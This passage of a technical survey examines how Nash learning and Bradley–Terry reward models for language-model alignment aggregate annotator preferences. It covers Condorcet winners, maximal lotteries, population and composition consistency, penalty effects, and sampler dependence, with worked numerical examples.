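where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three annotators the exponent is −1/2, so a hundred times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. The result still holds when some responses tend to rank higher than others, provided that their popularity weights stay within fixed bounds. Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning is likely to produce varied responses and preserve minority preferences.

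Much of this mixing comes from having few annotators. In the model with unequal weights, the probability that a random person prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so in an unlimited population the response with the largest weight would be a Condorcet winner. Suppose one response has twice the weight of every other. Two thirds of the population prefer it to any given rival, but a majority of three randomly chosen annotators prefers the rival 26% of the time. With enough rivals, the response with the largest weight will almost certainly lose to some of them. The equilibrium then mixes because of which annotators were sampled, even though the population has a clear winner.

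Real votes contain far fewer cycles than random rankings do. Todd and Volić counted Condorcet winners in four large collections, and *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) did the same for proposals from an experiment in Finland.

| Votes | Contests | Share with a Condorcet winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
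| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |
| Polls on an online voting service | 22,309 | 73.6% |
| Topics in the Finnish experiment | 41 | 93% |

The online polls are small, averaging 33 ballots among those with a winner, so ties may explain why some of the other polls have no winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which also covers rankings from sources such as the Tour de France, found a Condorcet winner in 86% of cases overall but in only 37% of the city rankings. In another 28% of the city rankings, some option was unbeaten but tied with at least one other.

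Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that the absence of a Condorcet winner is possible but probably not widespread. They also cite simulations with 15 voters whose preferences follow a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty. Most elections have fewer than ten candidates, but a language model can write thousands of different answers to one prompt. Evidence from elections may therefore understate how often the equilibrium mixes.

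There is little direct evidence about language models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model it selected from an early set of Chatbot Arena votes. The data violated a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k by at least the larger of those two margins. But these win rates compare models across many prompts, while training involves a separate game for each prompt. A model that wins overall may lose or be part of a cycle on any one prompt.

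Cycles among responses to the same prompt are hard to measure because most datasets have only two responses per prompt. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on several criteria. For example, it might record that A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty. Changing the criterion between pairs has the same effect as changing the annotators, which the previous section showed can create a cycle that nobody holds. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects of a knowledge test, but its "voters" were measures such as accuracy and running time, and it counted cycles anywhere in the ranking. Neither paper measures how often people's opinions of responses form a cycle at the top.

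### What the reference policy adds

A trained model may divide its probability between two responses without any cycle, because of the penalty for leaving the reference policy μ. The first section worked this out for a 60% majority. If a share P of the pool prefers a to b, the win rate of a exceeds that of b by P − 1/2, and the penalised equilibrium satisfies

log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(μ(a)/μ(b)) + (P − 1/2)/τ.

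The pool contributes only the last term, and τ determines how much that term counts. If μ gives both responses equal probability, the penalised equilibrium plays a with these probabilities:

| Share preferring a | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 78% |
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 73% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
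| 99% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With τ = 0.25, the shares in the table are close to proportional for majorities of up to 75%. With a 99% majority, however, the remaining 1% of people get a 12% share, and the policy would still play b 12% of the time if everyone preferred a. No single value of τ gives proportional shares for every split. Munos and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 0.02 and used 0.008 in their main experiments. At that value, with an even reference policy, the penalty noticeably evens out the shares only when the split is very close, and a 40% minority gets a share of about four in a million.

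The reference policy μ rarely gives two full-length answers similar probabilities. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the probabilities of two answers can easily differ by a factor of a million. At τ = 0.008, a 60% majority multiplies the odds of its response by about 270,000. If μ made the minority's response a million times more likely, the trained policy would still produce it more often.

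We therefore cannot infer the population's opinion from the policy alone. With an even reference policy, a policy that plays response a 73% of the time could come from a 60% majority with τ = 0.1 or a 50.8% majority with τ = 0.008. It could also come from an evenly divided pool if μ already played a 73% of the time. The penalty keeps probability on responses that the reference policy tends to produce, whether or not a minority wants them.

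### Majority rule or proportional shares

Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend the way the equilibrium treats majorities. They argue that a model should give the response a majority ranks first or, if there is none, the Condorcet winner, which they describe as a consensus choice. They want a mixture only when the population has no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues worry that always giving one response suppresses minority preferences, especially when a prompt asks for an opinion rather than a fact.

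If 60% of people prefer a and 40% prefer b, always playing a gives 60% of people the response they prefer. Under a proportional policy, which plays a 60% of the time, a randomly chosen person gets their preferred response with probability 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52. Proportionality lowers the average chance of getting the preferred response by eight percentage points but raises the minority's chance from zero to 40%. The proportional policy would also lose a vote against "always a", which wins 54% of comparisons between them.

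Majority rule has a clear advantage on questions with a correct answer. If 60% of annotators recognise the right answer and the others make a mistake, a proportional policy gives the wrong answer in 40% of conversations. A proportional policy also gives small groups power they perhaps should not have. If 1% of annotators like answers that insult the user, it insults one user in a hundred.

The case for proportional shares is stronger for matters of taste and opinion. A language model answers a prompt many times and can vary its response, whereas an election usually has to fill a single office. Majority rule can leave the same people in the minority on every prompt, as the five-prompt example showed. A proportional policy would give them their choice some of the time on each prompt. Proportional shares are also less sensitive to errors in the pool. Near an even split, an error of one percentage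 point can reverse the majority and change the whole policy, but under a proportional rule it would move only one percentage point of probability.

A proportional policy still does not match responses to the people who want them. In the 60–40 population, a member of the majority gets the unwanted response 40% of the time and a member of the minority gets it 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues proved that exact shares cannot be computed from the pooled probabilities when there are three or more responses, though their algorithm approximates proportionality.

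The two ideals also treat compromises differently. Suppose 40% of people favour a, 35% favour b and 25% favour c, and everyone ranks a balanced response d second. Then d beats a by 60% to 40%, b by 65% to 35% and c by 75% to 25%, so the equilibrium always plays d. Random dictatorship never plays d, because it is nobody's favourite, so most people would usually get a response they like less than d. But if the group that favours a grows to 51%, a beats every other response, and the equilibrium always plays a, even though 49% of people still prefer d to a.

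## Merging pools: what population consistency guarantees

Developers often build a pool from smaller ones, for example by joining two datasets or hiring annotators in another country. Each smaller pool has its own preference probabilities and equilibrium. A rule is *population-consistent* if any lottery it chooses for each of two separate electorates is also one it chooses for their union. Maximal lotteries have this property, so the unpenalised equilibrium has it too.

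The proof by Brandl and colleagues is short. Let λ be pool A's share of the combined pool. Each merged margin is then λ times the margin in A plus (1 − λ) times the margin in B. Averaging over responses does not disturb this, so for any lottery p and any opponent q,

margin of p over q in the union = λ·(margin of p over q in A) + (1 − λ)·(margin of p over q in B).

If p is an equilibrium of both pools, neither term on the right is ever negative, so the left side is never negative and p is an equilibrium of the union. This holds for every λ, so the relative size of the pools does not matter.

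The cyclic population from the first section, for instance, has margins of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and its equilibrium assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 to a, b and c. A more evenly divided population with margins of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.10 has the same equilibrium, because the equilibrium depends only on the ratios between the margins. Any mixture of the two populations keeps those ratios, so it has the same equilibrium too.

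The union may also gain equilibria that neither pool had. Suppose that in pool A response a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 0.2, and that in pool B all three results are reversed. In each pool, the only equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. If the pools are merged with equal weight, every pair is tied, so every lottery is an equilibrium, including "always a". A stronger condition, which voting theorists call *reinforcement*, requires the union to choose exactly the lotteries that the two electorates have in common. Maximal lotteries fail it in cases like this one, but Brandl and colleagues point out that reinforcement and population consistency coincide whenever the equilibrium is unique. The equilibrium is unique if an odd number of annotators each rank all the responses.

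### The penalised equilibrium

The penalised equilibrium also has the property, provided that both pools use the same reference policy μ and the same penalty strength τ. Taking logarithms of its fixed-point equation gives

log π(y) = log μ(y) + P(y ≻ π)/τ + constant.

Horwitz and colleagues write the equilibrium in this form to show that the preference probabilities enter linearly. If the same π solves the equation for pool A and for pool B, we can multiply the first equation by λ and the second by 1 − λ and add them to get the same equation with the merged probabilities in place of P. So π also solves the equation for the union. Munos and colleagues proved that the penalised game has only one equilibrium, so π is the equilibrium for the merged pool. The penalised equilibrium therefore satisfies reinforcement as well.

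If the pools used different reference policies, the same addition averages the log μ terms too, so π is the union's equilibrium for a reference policy whose log-probabilities are the weighted average of the two. Training on the union from either of the original reference policies will usually produce a policy other than π.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that Nash learning inherits the good properties of maximal lotteries because it approximates them. With a penalty, however, population consistency covers far fewer cases. If 60% of pool A and 70% of pool B prefer a to b, the unpenalised equilibrium always plays a in each pool and in their union. With τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, pool A plays a 73% of the time and pool B 88%. Because these two policies differ, population consistency does not constrain the union's policy, which plays a 82% of the time.

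### When the pools disagree

Merging two pools with different equilibria need not produce a pool whose equilibrium is a mixture of the two. For example, suppose that in pool A, 60% of annotators rank a, c, b and 40% rank c, a, b, and that in pool B, 60% rank b, c, a and 40% rank c, b, a.

| Pool | Prefer a to b | Prefer a to c | Prefer b to c | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 60% | 0% | always a |
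| B | 0% | 0% | 60% | always b |
| Equal union | 50% | 30% | 30% | always c |

The union's equilibrium puts all its probability on c, which has zero probability in each pool's own equilibrium. The pools don't have to be the same size, because c beats both a and b as long as A's share of the union is between one sixth and five sixths.

A penalty makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the policy for each pool alone plays c about 27% of the time, while the policy for the union plays it 79% of the time.

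Response c is a reasonable choice because every annotator in both pools ranks it first or second, and 70% of the union would prefer it to a coin toss between a and b. The Borda rule, which scores each response by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival, also picks a in pool A, b in pool B and c in the union. Under random dictatorship, by contrast, each response's probability in the union is the average of its probabilities in the two pools. Response a is chosen 60% of the time in pool A and never in pool B, so it is chosen 30% of the time in the union, where b is chosen 30% of the time and c 40%.

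The example matters more for audits, where a reviewer might train one policy on each country's data, check that both behave acceptably, and then approve a model trained on everything. Here the reviewer would have examined a and b, but the final model would always give c. Separate checks are conclusive only if the two policies are the same. Population consistency also lets a developer who can see only pool A and the union learn something about pool B. If p is pool A's equilibrium but not an equilibrium of the union, it cannot be an equilibrium of pool B.

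### The same weights on every pair

The proof multiplies every margin in pool A by the same λ. Joined data can violate this condition if the two projects allocated their annotators differently, because pool A's share of the comparisons then varies from pair to pair.

Take two pools with the same cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. All three margins are 0.2 in the first pool and 1/3 in the second, so both equilibria play each response a third of the time. Now let the second pool supply 90% of the comparisons between a and b but only 10% of the others. The merged margins are

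- a over b: 0.1 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 1/3 = 0.32
- b over c: 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 1/3 ≈ 0.213
- c over a: the same, 0.213

The rule for three-way cycles gives a, b and c probabilities of 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7 in the merged pool, even though the equilibrium for each separate pool is the uniform lottery.

The damage is greater if the cycles run in opposite directions. Suppose both pools have margins of 0.2, every majority is reversed in the second, and the 90% and 10% shares stay the same. Response b then beats both a and c by 0.16, so the merged pool's equilibrium always selects b, although each pool's own equilibrium would select it a third of the time.

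If both pools have the same Condorcet winner, unequal weights don't change the equilibrium. The winner's margins are positive in both pools, so their weighted averages are also positive, even if the weights differ from pair to pair. Unequal weights can break the guarantee only where the equilibrium is mixed or one of the relevant pairs is tied.

Developers can restore equal weights if each comparison is still labeled with its source dataset. To give each pool half the weight on every pair in the first example, they would weight the first pool's comparisons of a and b by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the second pool's by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, then swap the two factors for the other pairs. They could also fit one preference model to each dataset and average the two outputs with a fixed λ. Neither method requires knowing who the individual annotators were. But two datasets often have no prompts in common, and then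 at least one of the two models has to extrapolate on every prompt.

Adding up net wins instead of averaging win rates would formally avoid the problem. Counts from two pools add whatever the number of comparisons per pair, so the proof still holds. But the equilibrium would then depend on how often the developers asked about each pair. A 51% majority in 10,000 comparisons is a lead of 200, whereas a 90% majority in 100 comparisons is a lead of 80. Nash learning uses win rates, which do not have this defect.

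Repeated rounds of training raise the same issue. Munos and colleagues argue that developers can keep an old preference model and enrich it with new comparisons, whereas they must completely relearn a reward model once the policy has changed. Their argument assumes that annotators in every round come from the same distribution ν. If a company changes its contractors between rounds, the old contractors will have judged the early model's responses and the new ones the later model's, so the weights in the merged pool will differ from pair to pair.

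Setting labels by majority vote can also break the property, because the sign of an average is not the average of the signs. Suppose every majority in pool A's cycle has a margin of 0.2. In pool B, b beats a by 0.3, a beats c by 0.1 and c beats b by 0.1. If all the annotators in each pool vote on its labels, both equilibria are uniform. In an equal union, b has a majority of 0.05 over each rival, so if the whole union votes on the labels, the equilibrium always plays b.

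### The conflict with Condorcet winners

Other voting rules besides maximal lotteries are population consistent. The Borda score of a response in the union is the weighted average of its scores in the two pools, so a response with the top score in both also has the top score in the union. Random dictatorship has the property because its probabilities in the union are likewise weighted averages of those in the two pools. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applies voting rules to tests of AI systems, with each test as a voter. In that setting, population consistency means that a system that wins on two separate sets of tests also wins on the combined set. Of the nine rules in the paper, approval voting, plurality, Borda and maximal lotteries have the property, and of these four only maximal lotteries always choose a Condorcet winner when one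 exists.

Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic rule can satisfy population consistency and also always make a Condorcet winner the sole winner. An example with five annotators shows why, for rules that treat all annotators alike and all responses alike. Three annotators form one pool, with the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Nothing distinguishes the responses, so the rule must declare a three-way tie. The other two annotators form a second pool, with the rankings a, b, c and b, a, c. The rule must treat a and b alike in this pool, so its winners include b or c. That response wins in both pools, so by population consistency it must be among the winners in the union. But among all five annotators, a beats both b and c by three to two, so a is the Condorcet winner and has to win alone.

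The conflict needs at least five voters. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) names three symmetric rules that avoid it with up to four. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) reports that without the symmetry requirement, the conflict first appears at nine voters.

Lotteries avoid this problem because they describe a tie more precisely. The first pool's only equilibrium puts probability 1/3 on each response, while the second pool's equilibria are all the mixtures of a and b. No lottery is an equilibrium of both pools, so population consistency does not restrict the equilibria of the merged pool.

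A developer who replaces the equilibrium with its single most likely response loses this protection. That procedure still picks any Condorcet winner, but it no longer involves chance, so the 1978 theorem applies. The table gives an example without ties.

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Equal union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin of b over a | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Margin of b over c | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
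| Margin of a over c | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Equilibrium | a 44%, b 22%, c 33% | always a | always b |

Response a is the most likely response in both pools but has zero probability in the union. Two models with the same most likely response may therefore come from pools that do not agree in the sense the guarantee requires.

Rules designed to protect the worst-off group also violate population consistency. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proves this for the lotteries it proposes when there are three or more options. The violation arises because merging pools can change which group does worst.

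### Composition consistency and the characterisation theorem

Language models can phrase one answer in many ways, and the number of phrasings should not decide how often the policy gives that answer. *Composition consistency* makes this exact. Two responses b and b' are variants if every annotator ranks them next to each other, in either order. The condition has two parts:

- Adding b' must not change the probability of any response other than b.
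- The variants must divide their combined probability as they would if they were the only responses available.

In the cyclic population, a has a probability of 0.50, b has 0.20, and c has 0.30. If a developer adds b', a rewording of b that 40% of annotators prefer to b, these probabilities stay the same because b would win a vote between the two phrasings.

Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. The theorem assumes a few background conditions, mainly that small changes in the population do not cause arbitrary changes in the set of chosen lotteries, and that the rule chooses a single lottery for almost every population.

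The first step of the proof shows why the theorem excludes proportional shares. In profile A from the discussion of pooling, 60% rank a, b, c and 40% rank c, b, a, so every pair splits 60–40. Let s be the probability that a rule gives the majority's choice when there are only two responses and they split 60–40. Everyone ranks a and b next to each other, so they count as variants. Together they receive s against c, and a receives a fraction s of that, or s². But everyone also ranks b and c next to each other, and treating those two as the variants gives a probability of s to a. The two results must be equal, so s² = s, and s is either 0 or 1. A proportional rule has s = 0.6, so it would have to give probabilities of both 36% and 60% to a.

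Population consistency then settles which of the two it is. The conditions require choosing the response everyone prefers in a unanimous pool, and they make every lottery acceptable in a tied pool. Any pool with a majority for a is a mixture of a pool unanimous for a and a tied pool. "Always a" is acceptable in both, so by population consistency it must be acceptable in the mixture.

This argument depends on the second part of composition consistency, which governs how variants divide their probability. Random dictatorship satisfies the first part, which voting theorists call *cloning consistency*, and it is population-consistent. Someone who favours proportional shares can therefore accept both of those conditions and reject the second part. Brandl and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem without the second part, but it requires the rule to choose Condorcet winners, which such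 a person would also reject. The theorem shows what follows from majority rule between two responses more than it justifies majority rule.

The original theorem describes a population only by the share of people with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt's 2026 paper proves the theorem for a finite number of voters, which is closer to a real pool of annotators. Their proof needs to assume that duplicating every voter leaves the outcome unchanged, which was built into the earlier framework. It is not known whether the theorem holds without this assumption. They also use a weaker continuity condition and allow irrational probabilities. They replace the condition that almost every population has a single lottery with the requirement that adding one suitable voter can always break a tie.

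They also show that the theorem requires an unlimited supply of possible responses. If the supply is finite, however large, other rules can satisfy both conditions, though any lottery they choose is still approximately maximal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues define the possible responses as all texts up to some maximum length. That set is finite, so the theorem singles out maximal lotteries only approximately in their setting.

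The penalised equilibrium does not fully share the second property. Suppose annotators divide evenly between a and b, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. The trained policy does the same. Now suppose the developer adds b', a rewording of b. If annotators divide evenly on every pair and the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, the trained policy's probability of a falls to one third.

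### Adding a group of annotators

Population consistency covers the case where a new group agrees with the existing pool. When it disagrees, a related property called *participation* guarantees that joining never leaves the group worse off by its own collective judgment. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) proves that a randomised rule can have this property and still always choose Condorcet winners.

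For maximal lotteries, let p be the equilibrium before the group joins and r the equilibrium afterwards. An equilibrium has a margin of at least zero over every other policy in its own pool, so r's margin over p is at least zero in the merged pool and at most zero in the old one. The merged margin is a weighted average of the old pool's margin and the new group's. The new group's margin for r over p must therefore be at least zero, which means r would not lose a vote between the two policies within that group.

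Deterministic rules that always choose Condorcet winners cannot guarantee this. Moulin proved in 1988 that under such rules some voters will sometimes get a better result by not voting, which voting theorists call the no-show paradox. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) used a computer search to show that the paradox is unavoidable for these rules when there are at least four options and at least 12 voters. For four options and up to 11 voters, the search found a rule that avoids it.

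In the earlier example, let pool A be the existing annotators and pool B those from a new country. If B supplies less than a sixth of the merged pool, the unpenalised policy still always plays a. Above a sixth, it switches to c, which everyone in B prefers to a. It switches to b, the favourite of most of B, only when B supplies more than five sixths of the pool.

Participation protects the joining group as a whole, not each member. Suppose 55% of the existing pool prefers a to b, but 80% of the new country prefers b. With equal weights, the merged pool prefers b by 62.5% to 37.5%, so the policy switches from a to b, and the 20% of new annotators who prefer a are worse off than if their country had not joined. The argument also requires the newcomers to have the same weight on every pair. If they judge only some of the pairs, their comparisons can move the equilibrium in a direction that most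 of them dislike.

A penalty can violate participation even with equal weights. If 70% of the existing pool prefers a to b, then with τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the model plays a 88% of the time. If a new group of the same size joins and 60% of its members prefer a, support for a in the merged pool falls to 65% and the model plays a 82% of the time. Most of the newcomers prefer a, but their joining made the model play it less often because their majority was narrower than the existing pool's.

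## Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to the same pool approximates a Borda count

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can use the same pool of comparisons as Nash learning, but its Bradley–Terry reward combines people's preferences by a different voting rule. With enough data and a reward model that can give each response its own score, the reward ranks responses by *Borda score*, the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. That probability depends on which alternatives are drawn, so the reward depends on the response sampler as well as on the annotators.

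### From the loss to the Borda score

For a single prompt, let s(y) be the probability that the sampler draws response y. It draws two responses independently, and a random annotator picks one. Write F(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), so that the reward model predicts that y beats z with probability F(r(y) − r(z)). Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual choice:

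L(r) = −Σ s(y)·s(z)·P(y ≻ z)·log F(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Now change the score of one response y. The slope of log F is 1 − F, so raising r(y) reduces the loss on comparisons that y won and increases it on those that y lost. For each rival z, the two effects are −P(y ≻ z)·(1 − F) and (1 − P(y ≻ z))·F, which add up to F − P(y ≻ z). The derivative is therefore

∂L/∂r(y) = s(y)·Σ s(z)·[F(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

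At the minimum it is zero for every response the sampler can draw, which leaves

Σ s(z)·P(y ≻ z) = Σ s(z)·F(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the reward model's prediction of it. The fit reproduces each response's overall win rate, even if it mispredicts individual pairs. Every response is compared with the same set of responses under the same weights, so the right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for each one. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

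Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who derived it in 1929 for tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech restated it later. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry formula generated the results. Anderson and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2009 and stated the theorem in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the theorem to language models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They assumed unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and no restriction on the scores, and added a small penalty on large scores so that a minimum always exists. The version in the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues allows any way of sampling pairs, provided that the minimum exists.

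Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction the annotator received, such as whether to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. The Borda count then averages over instructions as well as people.

Training on the reward without a penalty produces a policy that always gives the response with the highest Borda score. With a penalty, the trained policy is proportional to μ(y)·exp(r(y)/τ), so responses with higher Borda scores gain more probability relative to the reference policy μ. Gölz and colleagues show that the same analysis applies to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

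### A population where the two methods disagree

In the colour example from the first section, 40% of people rank red first, then green, then blue, and 60% rank blue first, then red, then green. The equilibrium always plays blue. If five people in these proportions each compare all three pairs, red wins 7 comparisons (five against green and two against blue), blue wins 6 and green wins 2. With uniform sampling, red therefore has the highest Borda score and the highest reward.

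Solving the equations gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The table compares the reward model's predictions with the pool.

| Comparison | Share in the pool | Prediction of the fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

The model predicts that a majority prefers red to blue, although 60% of people prefer blue. Everyone prefers red to green, so red's score has to be well above green's. Only 60% prefer blue to green, so blue's score should be only slightly above green's. Together, these two comparisons put red above blue, and the 60% majority for blue over red is too small to reverse the order.

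If p is the share of people who rank blue first, blue wins 2p comparisons per person on average and red wins 2 − p. Blue gets the higher reward only if p exceeds two thirds, whereas the equilibrium is to play blue whenever p exceeds one half.

The methods can also disagree when majorities cycle. In the cyclic population from the first section, the equilibrium assigns a, b and c probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. These responses win an average of 1.05, 1.10 and 0.85 comparisons per person, so a policy that maximises the reward always plays b, the response with the lowest equilibrium probability.

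### The response sampler can change the winner

The sampler in the colour example need not be uniform. Let g be the share of sampled responses that are green. The Borda scores of red and blue are

- red: 0.5·s(red) + 0.4·s(blue) + 1·g
- blue: 0.6·s(red) + 0.5·s(blue) + 0.6·g

where a response counts as tying with itself. Red's lead is 0.4·g − 0.1·(1 − g) = 0.5·g − 0.1. Red therefore gets the higher reward exactly when green makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses. How the rest divides between red and blue makes no difference.

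For any mix of these two groups, blue needs the support of more than (1 + g)/2 of the annotators, where g is the fraction of samples that are green. That is 55% if a tenth of the samples are green, 75% if half are, and 95% if nine tenths are. Green affects the result even though nobody ranks it first, because everyone prefers red to green, while blue loses 40% of its comparisons with green.

In practice, the sampler is usually some version of the language model, so the reward changes as the model does. Suppose the first model gives the three answers equally often. The fitted reward favours red, and training on it makes green rare. Suppose the developers then collect new comparisons from the trained model, and only 5% of its answers are green. Blue now needs only 52.5% support, which it has, so it gets the higher reward even though the annotators' preferences have not changed.

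Rewordings of one answer have a similar effect. If the candidates are one red answer, one blue answer and two versions of the green one, and the sampler draws all four equally often, g rises from a third to a half. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that weights each response by the share of the response space closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-duplicates then split a single weight. The outcome still depends on how the developers measure distance between responses.

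Munos and colleagues prove that this kind of dependence is general. Unless the Bradley–Terry formula fits the preference probabilities perfectly, some other sampler over the same responses changes the differences between the fitted rewards. In their proof, they take a pair whose win rate the reward model gets wrong and sample one of the two responses more often. The pair then has more weight in the other response's Borda score, so the old rewards no longer reproduce that score and have to change. The ranking may stay the same, as it does in the colour example if g stays above 20%.

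### How far a preference model avoids this

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model is essentially invariant to the sampler, because it takes both responses as input. For a given pair, the expected loss is proportional to

−P·log q − (1 − P)·log(1 − q),

where q is the model's prediction. The best prediction is q = P, however often the pair appears. Changing the sampler changes the weight of the pair in the total loss but not the answer that minimises it. In the colour example, the preference model learns that 60% prefer blue to red at any value of g, so the equilibrium stays at blue.

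The argument assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent every probability. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise the quality of the estimates depends on the amount of data for each kind of pair. Suppose 90% of sampled answers are green, 5% are red and 5% are blue. In 10,000 sampled pairs, only about 50 compare red with blue, and red wins more than half of those about 6% of the time by chance. A uniform sampler would yield more than 2,000 such comparisons, making the chance of this error negligible. More data therefore solves the problem for the preference model but not for the reward model, which ranks red first at g = 90% even with unlimited data.

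A pair that the sampler never produces is a harder case. Suppose annotators compare red with green and blue with green, but never red with blue. The reward model ranks red above blue because red wins more often against green. A preference model has to extrapolate from the other pairs, so it may also wrongly predict that annotators prefer red to blue. An imperfect network can also lose accuracy on rare pairs by fitting common ones.

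Even an ideal preference model still depends on which annotators judge each pair and how often, as does a reward model.

### Why the match with Borda is only approximate

The derivation assumes that the sampler draws both responses independently from one distribution. A project that chooses pairs in another way may give each response different opponents. Let w(y, z) be the share of comparisons that involve y and z. The same calculation gives

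Σ w(y, z)·F(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ w(y, z)·P(y ≻ z),

so the fit still predicts the right number of wins for each response, but a larger share of wins no longer guarantees a higher reward. Suppose x beats y 60% of the time, y beats z 90% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula holds, so x beats z about 93% of the time. If x meets y 90 times and z 10 times, it wins about 63% of its comparisons. If y also meets z 300 times, it wins 78% of its own. The reward model nevertheless ranks x above y, because it allows for the weaker opposition y faced.

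If there are three responses and annotators compare every pair, some independent sampler always reproduces the pair frequencies. With four or more responses, there may be no such sampler, and Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to cases where none exists. They point out that Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by a Bradley–Terry fit, shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

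Pukdee and colleagues describe the general case in a February 2026 paper. For any way of choosing pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears, so common pairs influence the fit most. They tested this on synthetic preferences, only some of which followed the Bradley–Terry formula. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to the predicted target in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the formula and 6.6 points when they did not. Part of the second error would remain with any amount of data, because no Bradley–Terry model can match those preferences exactly.

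They also state that the Bradley–Terry formula is exact if, for each prompt, a project draws the preferred and rejected responses independently, for example from a good and a bad generator. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a preferred response to its probability as a rejected one. The condition fails if, for example, someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

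Even when the Bradley–Terry formula fits exactly, maximizing reward and finding a Nash equilibrium can give different results if the policy is restricted. In an example by Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the formula predicts every comparison correctly. Both methods choose the second response when the policy is unrestricted. If the policy must play the first response twice as often as the second, reward maximization plays them with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, for an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always playing the third. But the third response beats that mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons on average, so the Nash equilibrium always plays the third. A strong penalty for leaving the reference policy can act as such a restriction.

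Sparse data is another reason for caution. Pukdee and colleagues find that a reward is easier to learn when differences between scores are large and when *connectivity* is high, meaning that the compared pairs link the scores of the responses that matter later. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Accuracy was 82.2% for the model trained on UltraFeedback and 74.0% for the one trained on Anthropic's data, which had much lower connectivity to the test set. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

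### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

If every annotator prefers one response to another, the first has the higher Borda score, since anyone who ranks the second above some rival also ranks the first above it. An unrestricted reward model therefore satisfies unanimity. Real reward models can violate it because they compute all their scores from shared parameters.

Suppose a reward model can use only length, so that r = w × (number of sentences). Three responses have 2, 3 and 30 sentences, and every annotator ranks the 3-sentence response first, the 2-sentence response second and the 30-sentence response last. The comparison between the two short responses pushes w up, but they differ by only one sentence. The other two comparisons push w down, with differences of 27 and 28 sentences. The fitted w is therefore negative, and the 2-sentence response gets a higher reward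 than the 3-sentence one, even though every annotator preferred the 3-sentence one.

A more flexible model would handle this case, but the problem is not limited to length. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are linear in a fixed list of features. For a broad family of training losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, there is a set of responses and a population for which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer classes of reward models in 2026. These theorems show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. A preference model also shares parameters across pairs, so it too can be inaccurate on any particular pair.

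### Majority-vote labels turn Borda into Copeland

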